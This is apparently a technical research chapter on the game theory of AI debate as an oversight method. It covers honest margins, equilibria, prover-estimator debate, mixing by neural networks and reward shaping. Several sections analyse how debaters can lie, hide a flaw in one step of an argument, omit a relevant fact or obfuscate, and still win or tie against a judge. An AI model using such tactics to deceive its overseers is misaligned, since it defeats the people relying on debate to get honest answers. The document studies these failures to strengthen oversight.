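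| H1's payoff against L | H2's payoff against L | Value | Optimal strategies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 | any mixture of H1 and H2 |
| 0.6 | 0 | 0 | any mixture of H1 and H2 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | every strategy, including L |
| −0.6 | −0.4 | 0 | only L |

The top row shows the original game. In the third row, the judge can no longer tell the lie from the truth, so the lie does not lose to any strategy. Every pair of strategies is therefore an equilibrium, including the pair in which both debaters lie. Interchangeability still holds, which here means that a debater can replace an honest argument with a lie without lowering their payoff.

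In the second row, H2 no longer beats the lie, but H1 does, so a debater that lies with probability ℓ loses 0.6ℓ on average to an opponent who plays H1. One honest strategy that reliably beats the lie is enough to keep lying out of every equilibrium, even if other honest strategies do not beat it.

### Choosing an answer, then arguing for it

Kovařík and Carey show how wrong answers can be optimal even when nobody states a falsehood. Their model splits a debate into an answering phase and an argument phase. After both debaters have answered, they take turns arguing and hear everything the other says, so the argument phase is a zero-sum game with its own value for each pair of answers. Debaters who expect to argue as well as possible can work out these values in advance. The answering phase then reduces to a table like the ones above, with a row and a column for each possible answer and the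 value of the resulting argument in each cell.

"(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?" defines a debate's error as the distance between the winning answer and the true one. It calls a debate truth promoting if every equilibrium leads to a true answer, and *ε-truth promoting* if the error is at most ε in every equilibrium. An honest equilibrium isn't enough if dishonest ones also exist. This requirement is sensible because developers can't choose which equilibrium training will find.

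To see when debates meet this standard, Kovařík and Carey study a simple version called *feature debate*. The world is a long list of facts, called features, and the true answer is a number between 0 and 1 that depends on some of them. A coin flip decides who starts. Each debater states a number, and then they take turns revealing features until each has revealed *N*. They can't misreport a feature, since the judge could check it and penalise the lie. The judge's estimate is the average answer across all the worlds that fit the revealed features. Each debater's score is the distance between the opponent's number and this estimate, minus the distance between its own number and the estimate.

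The debater with the higher answer wants to push the estimate up, the other wants to push it down, and speaking last is an advantage. The final estimate is *lo* when the debater pushing down speaks last and *hi* when the debater pushing up speaks last. The optimal answers are exactly the numbers from *lo* to *hi* (Kovařík and Carey, Lemma 8).

The reason is short. The estimate ends at *lo* or *hi* with equal probability. An answer between them has distances to *lo* and *hi* that add up to *hi* − *lo*, wherever in the interval it lies. An answer outside the interval has a larger total, by twice its distance from the interval. Averaged over the coin flip, Alice's payoff is therefore

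(distance of Bob's answer from the interval) − (distance of Alice's answer from the interval).

The published proof has an extra factor of one half in this formula, but the lemma holds either way. Any answer inside the interval is optimal for Alice, whatever Bob says.

### A debate with many best answers

Suppose the question is how much a patient benefits, on a scale from 0 to 1, from two drugs that interact. The benefit is 0 with neither drug, 1 with exactly one, and 0.8 with both. The judge believes the patient takes each drug with probability 1/2, independently of the other. The patient actually takes both, so the true answer is 0.8. Each debater may reveal one fact, even an irrelevant one such as the patient's shoe size.

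The judge's estimate depends on what comes out:

- If neither drug comes up, the estimate is (0 + 1 + 1 + 0.8)/4 = 0.7.
- If the judge learns of one drug, it is (1 + 0.8)/2 = 0.9.
- If the judge learns of both, it is 0.8.

A debater who wants a high estimate and speaks last can always get 0.9, by mentioning the shoe size if the opponent has mentioned a drug, or one drug if the opponent has mentioned the shoe size. When the debater who wants a low estimate speaks last, the opponent's best opening is to mention one drug. The last speaker then mentions the other drug, and the estimate is 0.8. So *lo* is 0.8, *hi* is 0.9, and every answer from 0.8 to 0.9 is optimal.

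Suppose Alice gives the true answer, 0.8, and Bob answers 0.9. If Bob speaks last, the estimate is 0.9 and Alice's payoff is −0.1. If Alice speaks last, the estimate is 0.8 and her payoff is 0.1. She averages 0, the same as if Bob had told the truth. It is also an equilibrium for both debaters to answer 0.9, in which case the winning answer is certain to be wrong. Bob's case for 0.9 contains no false statements, but it leaves out one of the drugs.

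If each debater could reveal two facts, either one could reveal both drugs without the other's help, and 0.8 would be the only optimal answer. Kovařík and Carey prove more generally that a feature debate is truth promoting if each debater can reveal at least as many features as the answer depends on.

In the drug debate, Alice's payoff changed from −0.1 to 0.1 when she spoke last. Kovařík and Carey suggest that if reversing the speaking order changes the payoffs a lot, the debate is probably far from truth promoting.

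This test can miss failures, though. Suppose the judge starts at even odds on a claim, and there are eight independent pieces of evidence, five that each double the odds and three that each halve them. Together they give odds of 4 to 1, so the true answer is 80%. If each debater can make only three arguments, one presents three pieces for the claim and the other presents three against, and the judge stays at 50% whoever speaks first. The only equilibrium answer is therefore 50%, which is wrong. A debater that gives the true answer loses 0.3 on average to one that says 50%.

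### The honest margin

What would rule out such cases? Take a debate with free answers and symmetric rules, and suppose that some honest strategy *h* has two properties:

- *h* never has a negative expected payoff, whatever the opponent does.
- *h* has an expected payoff of at least *g* against every dishonest strategy, where *g* is greater than 0.

The number *g* is the *honest margin*. With it, a short proof shows that nobody lies in any equilibrium.

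1. The value is 0 by symmetry, and *h* has a floor of 0, so *h* is optimal for either debater.
2. Let (*x*, *y*) be any equilibrium, and let ℓ be the probability that Bob's strategy *y* lies. Equilibria are interchangeable, so (*h*, *y*) is an equilibrium too, and Alice's payoff in it is 0.
3. But *h* earns at least *g* when Bob lies and at least 0 when he doesn't, so Alice's payoff is at least *g*ℓ. Since *g*ℓ can't be more than 0, ℓ must be 0.

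The same steps with the roles exchanged show that Alice never lies either.

The result depends on the margin, since none of the three steps requires *h* to be honest. If some dishonest strategy never lost and beat every honest strategy by *g*, the same proof would show that no debater is ever honest at equilibrium. The zero-sum structure turns an advantage for one strategy into a conclusion about all equilibria, but the judge, the rules and the debaters' abilities determine whether the honest side has that advantage.

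Even under this condition, a debater can gain by lying against some opponents. Suppose a clumsy honest strategy loses to the lie by 0.8. A debater facing that strategy would gain by lying, but the strategy can't be part of an equilibrium, because the debater using it could switch to *h* and stop losing. The dominance result of Li and colleagues, described earlier, is stronger because it makes honesty a best response to every opponent.

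### How much lying an approximate equilibrium allows

Now suppose the debaters are only close to equilibrium, so that neither can gain more than ε by changing strategy. Let *r* be Alice's expected payoff, and let ℓ<sub>A</sub> and ℓ<sub>B</sub> be the probabilities that Alice and Bob lie.

- If Alice switched to *h*, she would get at least *g*ℓ<sub>B</sub>. She now gets *r*, so *g*ℓ<sub>B</sub> − *r* ≤ ε.
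- If Bob switched to *h*, he would get at least *g*ℓ<sub>A</sub>. He now gets −*r*, so *g*ℓ<sub>A</sub> + *r* ≤ ε.

Adding the two inequalities cancels *r*, because one debater's payoff is the negative of the other's, and leaves

ℓ<sub>A</sub> + ℓ<sub>B</sub> ≤ 2ε/*g*.

The probabilities that Alice and Bob lie therefore sum to at most 2ε/*g*. With *g* = 0.5 and ε = 0.05, the sum is at most 0.2, so neither debater lies more than 20% of the time, and they can't both lie that often. If one model plays both sides with the same strategy, each side lies at most 10% of the time.

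No better limit is possible in general. Suppose H1 beats the lie by 0.5 and H2 beats it by only 0.25. Alice always plays H2, while Bob plays H1 80% of the time and lies the other 20%. Alice averages 0.05 and could get 0.1 by switching to H1. Bob averages −0.05 and could get 0 by never lying. Bob can therefore lie 20% of the time even though neither player could gain more than 0.05 by switching.

The margin has to hold on every question the debaters face. An average over questions can hide failures. In OpenAI's MNIST experiment, honesty won comfortably on average, but the margin may have been negative on some images. If the margin fails on a known 2% of questions, a debater could still switch to *h* on the other 98%, so the proof applies to those. Each debater's limit then rises from 0.2 to at most 0.22.

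### Where a margin could come from

Irving and colleagues' central claim, that lying is harder than refuting a lie, is an informal way of saying that *g* is positive. The proof also requires that the debaters be able to carry out the strategy *h*, which is why obfuscated arguments are a problem.

Suppose Alice claims that a very large number is prime. She divides the possible factors into ten ranges and claims that none of the ranges contains a factor. Both debaters can tell from a quick test that the number isn't prime, but neither can find a factor in a reasonable time. If Bob has to name the false claim, he can only guess.

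*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* changes the rules so that Alice breaks her claim into parts and Bob only has to estimate the probability that each part is true. Alice then picks one part to continue with and earns reward if she correctly predicts whether Bob's probability was too high or too low. In the example, Bob can give each of the ten claims a 10% chance of being false. Alice knows no better than he does where the factor is, so she can't exploit his estimates.

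Only Alice chooses an answer in this protocol, so symmetry doesn't force the value to 0, and the size of her payoff becomes informative. Her payoff depends on the depth *d*, which is the number of times she breaks a claim into parts, and on ρ, which measures how sensitive her argument is to errors. If each part has at most a probability *e* of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρ*e* of being wrong. If Alice is honest and can answer every part of an argument with sensitivity ρ, she earns at least 1/ρ<sup>*d*+1</sup>. If she is right on only a fraction of the questions, Bob can hold her average payoff to roughly that fraction of 1/ρ<sup>*d*+1</sup>, with only moderately more computing power than she has. Developers could therefore judge from Alice's average payoff whether training had worked, provided Bob was playing well.

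Here 1/ρ<sup>*d*+1</sup> replaces *g*, and the proof that Alice answers correctly is similar to the one above. The bound on her error rate includes 2ε/*g*, plus terms for Bob's limited computing power and for questions where Alice has no suitable argument. The result uses a slightly different kind of equilibrium, a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which Alice commits to a strategy and Bob then responds to it. Alice must go first because the proof constructs Bob's strategy from hers.

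The margin can be very small, which places strict demands on training. In the earlier example, where two thirds of the published papers support a claim, ρ is 4, so at depth 2 *g* is 1/4³, or about 0.016. For the theorem to guarantee that Alice is right on more than 95% of questions, neither debater can have more than about 0.00016 left to gain after training. Alice must also have a suitable argument on all but about one question in 6,400. These conditions are sufficient but may not be necessary. The guarantee also depends on the exact definition of sensitivity. An earlier version of the paper defined it differently, which introduced an error into the main theorem. The July 2026 revision corrects this.

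### The premise in the safety case

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, written in 2025 with the prover-estimator protocol in mind, states its honesty requirement in two ways that aren't equivalent. It requires both debaters to be honest at the global equilibrium, then explains this as meaning that no dishonest answer would earn a higher reward. The explanation is weaker because it allows a lie that earns the same reward as the truth. In the version of the H1, H2 and L game where every outcome is a draw, no lie earns more than the truth, but both debaters can lie at equilibrium. Ruling this out requires the lie to earn strictly less than the truth, which a positive *g* ensures.

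The safety case relies on the stronger claim that in *any* approximate global equilibrium, the system makes mistakes in at most a stated small fraction of cases. A margin would support a claim of this form in a symmetric debate. For example, to keep each debater's lies below 1% with *g* = 0.5, training would have to bring both debaters within 0.0025 of equilibrium. The safety case treats reaching the equilibrium as a separate claim that needs its own evidence.

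The sketch's argument for correctness at equilibrium relies on a hypothetical process called M and doesn't mention a margin. M would write out every possible argument and counterargument and have simulated human judges decide every branch. The developer must show that debate gives nearly the same outputs as M, and that M's outputs are mostly true even after small disturbances. A mathematical proof about the protocol could establish the match with M. The truth of M's outputs depends on whether step-by-step arguments can establish the relevant truths, and on whether human judges and the models that imitate them are free of large systematic errors. The sketch proposes testing the judges with trial debates on questions with known answers, but acknowledges that the results might not carry over to questions whose answers nobody can check. It leaves blank the space for evidence that small disturbances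 don't matter.

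## Do language-model debaters meet the theorem's conditions?

Language-model debaters mostly meet the theorem's conditions. A debate with a length limit and a fixed judge has a value if each debater can choose at random among its strategies. This last condition can fail because a single neural network may be unable to represent the right mixture of strategies, or may not retain a random choice it made earlier in the debate.

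The version of the minimax theorem proved earlier has three conditions:

- Each debater has finitely many pure strategies.
- Each debater may use any mixture of them.
- The expected payoff is linear in each mixture. If Alice plays one strategy 70% of the time and another 30% of the time, she gets 0.7 times the first payoff plus 0.3 times the second.

The third condition holds when the reward is the average score from a fixed judge. Maurice Sion's 1958 theorem weakens this condition, requiring only that the payoff be concave in Alice's choice and convex in Bob's. Concave means that averaging two of Alice's strategies earns her at least the average of their payoffs, and convex is the same condition from Bob's side. But both players must choose from convex sets, which contain every average of their members.

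### Finite and infinite debates

If a model chooses from 100,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) and a debate can run to 10,000 tokens, there are about 10<sup>50,000</sup> possible transcripts. A pure strategy specifies what to write after every unfinished transcript, so there are far more strategies than transcripts, but still finitely many.

Developers can only train networks of some particular design, but the number of such networks is finite too. If a network has *p* weights and a computer stores each in 16 bits, there are at most 2<sup>16*p*</sup> different networks. A payoff table could therefore have a row for each network Alice could be and a column for each network Bob could be. If both sides may draw their network at random, the minimax theorem applies to this table. Its value can differ from the value between unlimited debaters, since the table might not include any Bob that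 can find a certain flaw.

Without a length limit, a debate may have no value. Suppose the judge always sides with the longer argument. Whatever mixed strategy Bob uses, there is some length that his arguments almost never exceed, so Alice can beat him almost every time by writing more. Bob can do the same to her. Alice therefore can't guarantee herself more than −1, and Bob can't guarantee holding her below 1. This is a version of Abraham Wald's game from 1945, in which two players each name a whole number and the larger number wins. With a length limit, both debaters write as much as they can and the value is 0.

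Limiting the size of the choices isn't always enough. In 1957 Sion and Philip Wolfe published a game in which each player picks a number from 0 to 1 and there is still no value. Khan, Pedersen and Stinchcombe (2026), in *All Games Have Equilibria*, describe it as a contest over two battlefields. Each player splits one unit of force between them, and Bob already has an extra half unit on the second. If Alice sends *x* to the first battlefield and Bob sends *y*, Alice's payoff is:

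- −1 if *y* is greater than *x* but less than *x* + ½, in which case Bob wins both battlefields;
- 0 if *y* equals *x* or *x* + ½;
- 1 otherwise.

Alice can guarantee an expected payoff of at least 1/3 by choosing 0, ½ and 1 with equal probability. Bob can limit her to at most 3/7 by choosing ¼, ½ and 1 with probabilities 1/7, 2/7 and 4/7. Sion and Wolfe proved that neither can do better, so a gap of 2/21, or about 0.1, remains even when both players randomize.

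The gap exists because the payoff jumps. Both players sometimes want a number just below ½, and it matters who gets closer, but there is no closest number. If they have to choose from a finite grid that includes 0, ½ and 1, the game has a value, but the value depends on the grid. Khan and colleagues find that it is 0.4 if both players have the same numbers available, 1/3 if Bob can get closer to ½ from below, and 3/7 if Alice can.

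Something similar could happen in a debate over numerical answers if the judge's verdict jumped at some threshold. Limiting the number of decimals would guarantee a value, but that value might depend on how many decimals each debater could use. An infinite game does have a value in mixed strategies when its payoffs are continuous and its strategy sets are compact (roughly, bounded and including their limits). A feature debate, for example, meets these conditions because its scores are distances between numbers.

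Khan and colleagues also prove that every game with bounded payoffs has an equilibrium if players can use a more general kind of probability, which can represent choices such as "just below ½". But this doesn't restore a unique value. In Wald's game, every payoff from −1 to 1 occurs at some equilibrium of this kind.

### Hiding a flaw in one of two steps

A finite game can also lack a value if the debaters can't mix. Suppose Alice has to defend a false claim with a two-step argument. She can hide the flaw in either step, and Bob has time to check only one. He wins if he checks the step with the flaw. Alice's payoffs are:

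| | Bob checks step 1 | Bob checks step 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Flaw in step 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Flaw in step 2 | 1 | −1 |

Whichever player has to commit to a pure strategy first always loses. If Alice always hides the flaw in step 2, for instance, Bob always checks step 2, and if Bob commits first, Alice puts the flaw in the step he ignores. With pure strategies, Alice can guarantee herself a payoff of only −1, and Bob can't hold her payoff below 1. Because these two numbers differ, the game has no value in pure strategies.

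If each player tosses a fair coin, Alice wins half the time and the value is 0. It no longer matters who commits first, because knowing that the other player will toss a fair coin doesn't help. *Simple Strategies for Large Zero-Sum Games with Applications to Complexity Theory* states the minimax theorem as the claim that a player loses nothing by going first and revealing its mixed strategy. The player who goes second doesn't need to mix, since some pure strategy is always a best response.

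Committing first is different from speaking first. Alice always writes her argument before Bob checks it, but he can't tell from reading it where the flaw is. He gains an advantage only if he knows her habits, for example from training against her.

Some debates have a value even if neither debater randomises. Suppose the debaters take turns, see everything that has been said, and can work out the consequences of every move, and the judge always gives the same verdict on the same transcript. Working backwards from the last move shows that one side has a strategy that always wins. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) describes debates of this kind in which the debater who proposes an answer has a winning strategy exactly when the answer is true. It also notes that a debater may still be unable to find the winning strategy. Real debaters have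 limited abilities, so one can hide a flaw in an argument that the other can see in full, and both may then need to randomise.

### Can a neural network mix?

Sion's theorem requires convex sets, and a set of networks usually isn't convex. We can't mix two networks by averaging their weights. For example, a network that multiplies its input by one weight and then by another returns the input unchanged if the weights are (1, 1) or (−1, −1). The average of these weights is (0, 0), which makes the network always return zero.

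Language models usually produce text by sampling, which allows some mixing. A single model can hide the flaw in step 1 half the time if it gives each option a probability of 50%. A model that always picks its most likely next token can't do this.

Sampling may not be enough for more complicated mixtures, though. Suppose Alice's strategy is to toss a coin at the start and then argue like network A or network B for the whole debate. A single network could imitate this by averaging A's and B's next-token probabilities, giving more weight to whichever network was more likely to have written the text so far. But it would have to compute both sets of probabilities, and a network the same size as A may be too small for that.

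Gidel, Balduzzi and colleagues (2020), in *A Limited-Capacity Minimax Theorem for Non-Convex Games*, study this problem for neural networks that play zero-sum games. The payoff can be a very irregular function of the weights, but it is linear in the distribution of moves that the network produces. Their argument has three steps:

1. If the players can mix networks freely, the game has a value under mild conditions.
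2. For any ε > 0, a mixture of finitely many networks is enough to get within ε of that value. The number needed grows roughly in proportion to the number of weights in each network, divided by ε².
3. One larger network can imitate such a mixture if it receives a random number as input. The number in effect selects which of the small networks to use. The larger network's size grows in proportion to how many small ones it has to imitate.

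It follows that a single pair of large networks can be in approximate equilibrium against much smaller ones. A player with *p* weights can have a strategy against which any network with up to about ε√*p* weights gets at most ε more than the other side can guarantee itself. For ε = 0.05, ignoring a constant and a logarithmic factor, a network with a trillion weights would be protected against networks with up to about 50,000 weights. The proof covers only a simple type of network with a single random input, so it doesn't directly apply to language models.

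A developer can avoid the problem by storing several versions of each debater and drawing one at random before each debate. The choice has to stay hidden from the opponent. In the hiding game, Alice's coin is useless if Bob can see how it landed. Similarly, a debater could learn its opponent's random choice if both are copies of the same model and use the same random seed.

Existing language models tend not to mix well when simply asked to play such games. *Failure to Mix* (2025) found that models could work out the correct mixed strategy but failed to carry it out. *Do Language Models Mix?* (2026) tested models on a version of matching pennies with unequal prizes. Matching pennies has the same structure as the hiding game. Without a random-number tool, the models played nearly pure strategies. Even when the prompt told them which probabilities to use, they usually chose the option with the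 higher probability. Showing them their past choices led them to alternate or fill quotas, which an opponent can predict.

Access to a random-number tool largely fixed the problem of carrying out a given mixture, but models still didn't reliably choose the right mixture. These experiments used prompted models. A model trained against an opponent that exploits its habits might learn better probabilities, and the game's value exists as long as the network can represent those probabilities.

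### Debaters that forget

If a player remembers everything it has seen and done, randomising at each step is as good as choosing a complete strategy at random beforehand. This is not true if the player forgets some of what it has seen or done, which game theorists call *imperfect recall*.

*Imperfect-Recall Games* (2024) gives an example of the problem. A penalty taker must choose left or right twice, and she has forgotten her first choice by the time she makes the second. She gets a proper shot only if the two choices match. The game is finite and zero-sum, but it has no equilibrium if she can only randomise separately at each choice.

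A debate can have the same problem. Suppose Alice hides a flaw in one of two steps, and a separate call to the model then writes her summary without seeing the argument. The summary has to gloss over the same step. If it glosses over the other one, the judge notices the flaw and Bob wins.

If Alice tosses a new coin for each choice, her two choices match half the time, and when they do, Bob misses the flaw half the time. She wins one debate in four, for a payoff of −0.5, and no other pair of probabilities guarantees her more. If she always picks step 1, her choices match, but a Bob who knows this always wins. Bob can't hold her below one win in two, a payoff of 0, because she can always choose the step he checks less often. The most Alice can guarantee herself is −0.5 and the lowest payoff Bob can hold her to is 0, so the game has no value.

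*Efficient representations for team and imperfect-recall equilibrium computation* (2026) explains that when players forget, the set of strategies they can form by randomising step by step may not be convex, in which case the minimax theorem doesn't apply.

Drawing one random number before the debate and showing it to Alice both times solves this problem. The number gives her a small amount of memory, so she can choose step 1 twice or step 2 twice with equal probability, and the value is 0 again.

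AI systems can realistically forget, because they may run as several copies that can't see each other's work, and some debates are designed to make them forget. In the last round of prover-estimator debate, Alice must answer questions about individual pieces of evidence without seeing the earlier debate, which stops her from adapting her answers to the path it took. If she randomised separately for each answer, she might contradict herself, so to play a mixed strategy she has to choose at random, in advance, among complete strategies whose answers are consistent.

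### When Alice has to commit first

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* defines a zero-sum game with finite sets of strategies, but it proves honesty only for Stackelberg equilibria, in which Alice commits to her strategy first.

1. Alice answers a yes-or-no question, and Bob estimates the probability that the answer is yes. Alice gets a small reward if a random draw using Bob's probability matches her answer.
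2. Alice predicts whether Bob's estimate is too high, too low or about right, and breaks her claim into parts.
3. Bob estimates how likely the parts are to be true, separately and in combination. If these estimates imply a different probability for the whole claim, Alice gains if she predicted the right direction and loses if she predicted the wrong one.
4. Alice picks one part, and steps 2 and 3 repeat with higher stakes. In the last round, human judgement replaces Bob's estimates of the parts.

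Suppose Bob says a claim is 90% likely, but his estimates for its parts imply only 60%. If Alice said 90% was too high, she earns 0.3 times the current stake on average. Bob's payoff is always the negative of hers.

If Alice is honest and has a suitable argument, she does well however Bob plays. If Bob starts with a wrong estimate, he must eventually contradict himself or the human judge. Because the stakes rise, Alice then recovers any earlier losses.

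When Alice is wrong, Bob needs estimates that she can't exploit. The proof constructs them by starting with equal probabilities for every possible answer. If Alice could gain more than a tiny amount from errors in these estimates, the proof adjusts them in the direction that removes her gain, and repeats this until she no longer can. Nobody could run this procedure, because it uses the true answers to find the errors. But it takes only a limited number of adjustments, which proves that a Bob of limited size exists.

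This Bob depends on the Alice he faces. If she is good at spotting arithmetic errors but knows no chemistry, his estimates have to be accurate about arithmetic but can be wrong about chemistry. An Alice who knew chemistry might beat him. The proof therefore doesn't provide a single Bob who could commit first and do well against every Alice.

The minimax theorem doesn't automatically remove this restriction, because the proof shows only that Bob has a good reply to each fixed Alice. Reversing the order of commitment would also require showing that he has a good reply to every mixture of Alices within his computing limit.

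The bound on the size of Bob's strategy includes a factor of 2<sup>3*q*</sup>, where *q* is the number of parts in each step. This factor is 512 with three parts and about a billion with ten. Bob's extra computation is modest only if Alice splits her claims into a few parts at a time.

### Why Alice is right on more than 1 − 5ε of questions

The main result for equilibria is that Alice answers more than a fraction 1 − 5ε of questions correctly. The 5ε term comes from comparing what she earns with what she could earn by being honest. This comparison is simplest with payoffs in units of 1/ρ<sup>*d*+1</sup>, the amount an honest Alice can guarantee on a suitable question.

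- An honest strategy earns at least 1 − 2ε on average. The 2ε allows for questions where Alice can't answer every part or where her argument is too sensitive.
- If Alice is wrong on a fraction γ of questions, some Bob can hold her to 1 − γ + ε. This ε comes from his limited computing power.
- At an approximate equilibrium, Bob may fall short of his best reply by up to ε, so Alice may earn up to 1 − γ + 2ε.
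- Alice can't gain more than ε by switching to the honest strategy, so (1 − 2ε) − (1 − γ + 2ε) is at most ε.

The last line gives γ ≤ 5ε, and the inequality is strict because both equilibrium errors are smaller than ε. The 95% accuracy in the earlier calculation corresponds to ε = 0.01.

Since the result assumes that Bob replies to Alice's current strategy, *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* recommends updating Bob several times for each update to Alice. If Bob falls behind, training may reward Alice for lies that a better reply would have exposed.

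### When the order stops mattering

The October 2026 protocol by Li and colleagues gives Bob a strategy that works against any strategy Alice uses. In the earlier example about a majority of published papers, a single random check gave him at least a one-in-four chance of catching a lie.

Suppose there are 99 papers and Alice says that 66 of them support the claim. A majority is 50, so if there is no majority, she must have misreported at least 17 of the 66. If Bob picks one of the 66 at random, his chance of picking a misreported paper is at least 17/66, or about 26%. He doesn't need to know which papers she misreported or how she chose them, and she can't lower his chance below this even if she knows that he will pick at random.

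For other kinds of argument, Bob gives each part a weight so that the weights add up to at most ρ and any set of errors large enough to change the conclusion has a total weight of at least 1. He then picks a part with probability proportional to its weight, so if errors have changed the conclusion, he has at least a 1/ρ chance of picking a false part. If no such weights exist, the argument is too sensitive to errors and Alice loses at once.

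The part Bob picks may itself need an argument, so the debate can continue for *d* levels before a person checks the final claim. The chance of catching a false answer is then at least 1/ρ<sup>*d*</sup>. With ρ = 4 and *d* = 2, that is 1 in 16. If Alice has to survive 100 separate runs, Bob catches a false answer more than 99.8% of the time. An honest Alice who can answer every part still wins every run.

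This is why the order of commitment stops mattering. If Alice commits first to honesty, no strategy of Bob's can beat her, and if Bob commits first to random checks, any lie has at most a small chance of surviving. His strategy is a best response only to within that small chance, because against an Alice who always misreported the same paper, he could do slightly better by checking that paper every time.

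The hiding game works the same way when the debaters repeat it. A random check finds the flaw half the time, so Alice survives all ten of ten runs about once in a thousand tries, even if she moves the flaw between runs.

The number of runs grows with ρ<sup>*d*</sup>, and Li and colleagues prove that this growth is unavoidable, up to a constant factor, for any protocol that can only put questions to the human judge and can't look inside the judge's reasoning. Random checks can still take far less work than checking every claim. Two levels of 99 parts each contain 9,801 final claims, whereas with ρ = 4 a false answer is caught in about one run in 16. But for an argument that fails if any one of its 99 parts is false, ρ is 99, and random checks save almost no work.

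## Which reward changes are harmless, and how large a change breaks the guarantee?

Developers may want to base debaters' rewards on more than winning. If they penalize length or bad formatting, or give one debater's reward more weight, the two rewards no longer add up to a constant. Some of these changes leave the equilibria interchangeable. For the others, the possible damage depends on how much the extra terms vary.

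### An exact test

A player's best responses stay the same if you multiply that player's payoffs by a positive number or add an amount that depends only on the opponent's strategy. For example, if Alice gets an extra 0.2 whenever Bob writes more than a page, she gets it whichever strategy she chooses, so the bonus gives her no reason to change her strategy.

Tewolde and Conitzer prove in *Game Transformations That Preserve Nash Equilibria or Best-Response Sets* that any other rule for converting a player's payoffs, outcome by outcome, changes the best responses in some game. For example, taking the logarithm of a debater's score preserves the order of the scores but can change which gambles are worth taking.

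Let *A*(*x*, *y*) be Alice's reward and *B*(*x*, *y*) be Bob's when they play *x* and *y*. The game is strategically equivalent to a zero-sum game, meaning that both players have the same best responses in the two games, if there is a positive number γ such that

γ*A*(*x*, *y*) + *B*(*x*, *y*) = *s*(*x*) + *t*(*y*),

where *s* depends only on Alice's strategy and *t* only on Bob's. To see why, multiply Alice's reward by γ and subtract *t*(*y*), which she can't influence. Then subtract *s*(*x*) from Bob's reward, which he can't influence. Their best responses haven't changed, and the new rewards add up to zero. The original game therefore has the same equilibria as a zero-sum game, and they are interchangeable.

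Three common cases pass the test:

- **Constant sum.** If the rewards always add up to 1, γ = 1 works.
- **Different scales.** If Alice gets 3*u* and Bob gets −*u*, γ = 1/3 works.
- **A charge for one's own strategy.** If Alice gets *u* − *c*(*x*) and Bob gets −*u*, the total is −*c*(*x*), which depends only on Alice's strategy. The equivalent zero-sum game pays Alice *u* − *c*(*x*), so the charge may change which strategies are optimal, but the equilibria remain interchangeable.

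A KL penalty resembles the third case but is more complicated, partly because a debater's penalty can depend on what its opponent says.

It can be hard to spot a zero-sum game by looking at the total reward. Heyman and Gupta (2019), in *On the Computation of Strategically Equivalent Rank-0 Games*, give this example, with Alice's payoff first in each cell:

| | Bob: rock | Bob: paper | Bob: scissors |
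|---|---|---|---|
| Alice: rock | −1, 9 | 6, 13 | 2, 5 |
| Alice: paper | 1, −1 | 8, 3 | −2, 7 |
| Alice: scissors | −3, 14 | 10, 6 | 0, 10 |

The players' total payoff varies from 0 to 19. But doubling Alice's payoffs and adding Bob's gives rows of (7, 25, 9), (1, 19, 3) and (8, 26, 10). The second row is the first minus 6, and the third is the first plus 1, so the game passes the test. It is rock-paper-scissors with rescaled payoffs and added terms that depend only on the opponent's choice. In its only equilibrium, both players choose each option a third of the time.

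Heyman and Gupta's algorithm checked tables with 10,000 rows and columns in 3.6 seconds on average. A debate has far too many strategies for that, but a developer could check small parts of the table by running all four pairings of two versions of Alice and two of Bob, with rewards on the same scale. If the extra terms are harmless, the total reward from pairing A1 with B1 and A2 with B2 must equal the total from pairing A1 with B2 and A2 with B1. A clear mismatch shows that γ = 1 fails, but equal totals in a few checks don't prove that it works everywhere.

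Terms that multiply the two players' choices together fail this test, and they can create many equilibria. In *Games of fixed rank*, Kannan and Theobald construct a game in which one player picks a number *i*, the other picks a number *j*, and their rewards add up to 4*ij*. If the players choose from the numbers 1 to 10, the game has 19 equilibria. Any choice of the same number by both players is an equilibrium, and the reward to each ranges from 2 when both pick 1 to 200 when both pick 10.

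### Strictly competitive games

A two-player game is *strictly competitive* if, whenever one player prefers one outcome to another, the other player prefers the reverse. Robert Aumann wrote in a 1987 survey that such games are zero-sum for a suitable choice of payoff scales. Adler, Daskalakis and Papadimitriou, in *A Note on Strictly Competitive Games* (2009), found that textbooks repeated this claim without proof, and gave two proofs. In terms of the test above, a game is strictly competitive exactly when γ*A* + *B* is constant for some positive γ.

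The result requires the players to have opposed preferences over mixed strategies as well as pure ones. Khan, Pedersen and Schrittesser (2024) prove a more general version in *Two-Person Adversarial Games are Zero-Sum* and warn that opposed preferences over pure strategies don't guarantee opposed preferences over mixed ones.

Football scoring shows the difference. A win is worth 3 points, a draw 1 and a loss 0, so each side's ranking of the results is the reverse of the other's. But both sides would prefer a coin toss for the win, worth 1.5 points on average, to a certain draw. Now apply this scoring to the earlier debate in which Alice hides a flaw in one of two steps and Bob can check only one, and suppose that either debater can force a draw by playing safe:

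| | Bob plays safe | Bob checks step 1 | Bob checks step 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice plays safe | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| Flaw in step 1 | 1, 1 | 0, 3 | 3, 0 |
| Flaw in step 2 | 1, 1 | 3, 0 | 0, 3 |

Both playing safe is an equilibrium, with 1 point each. Both choosing a step at random is another, with 1.5 points each. But if Alice plays safe while Bob chooses a step at random, that isn't an equilibrium, because she could raise her average from 1 to 1.5 by hiding a flaw instead. The equilibria therefore aren't interchangeable. If a win, draw and loss were worth 1, 0 and −1, all these pairs of strategies would be equilibria with value 0.

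Adler and colleagues' first proof shows why mixing matters. Let *a* be Alice's payoff and *b* be Bob's loss, both rescaled to run from 0 to 1. If preferences are opposed, *a* and *b* must be highest at the same outcome and lowest at the same outcome. Suppose *a* and *b* differ somewhere, and take the outcome where they differ most. The players can gradually shift probability from Alice's best outcome to her worst until the average *a* equals the value of *a* at that outcome. Since their preferences are opposed, the average *b* must match too, so the mixture has the same difference between *a* and *b*. But that difference is an average that includes Alice's best outcome, where *a* and *b* are equal, so it must be smaller than the largest difference. This is a contradiction, so *a* and *b* are equal everywhere.

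### Strategically zero-sum games

Moulin and Vial, in *Strategically zero-sum games* (1978), studied a wider class that includes every game that passes the test above. For each game in this class, there is a zero-sum game in which both players would rank their own strategies the same way against any strategy of the opponent's. Moulin and Vial showed that these are exactly the games in which the players can't improve on a completely mixed equilibrium, one where both use every pure strategy with positive probability, by correlating their choices.

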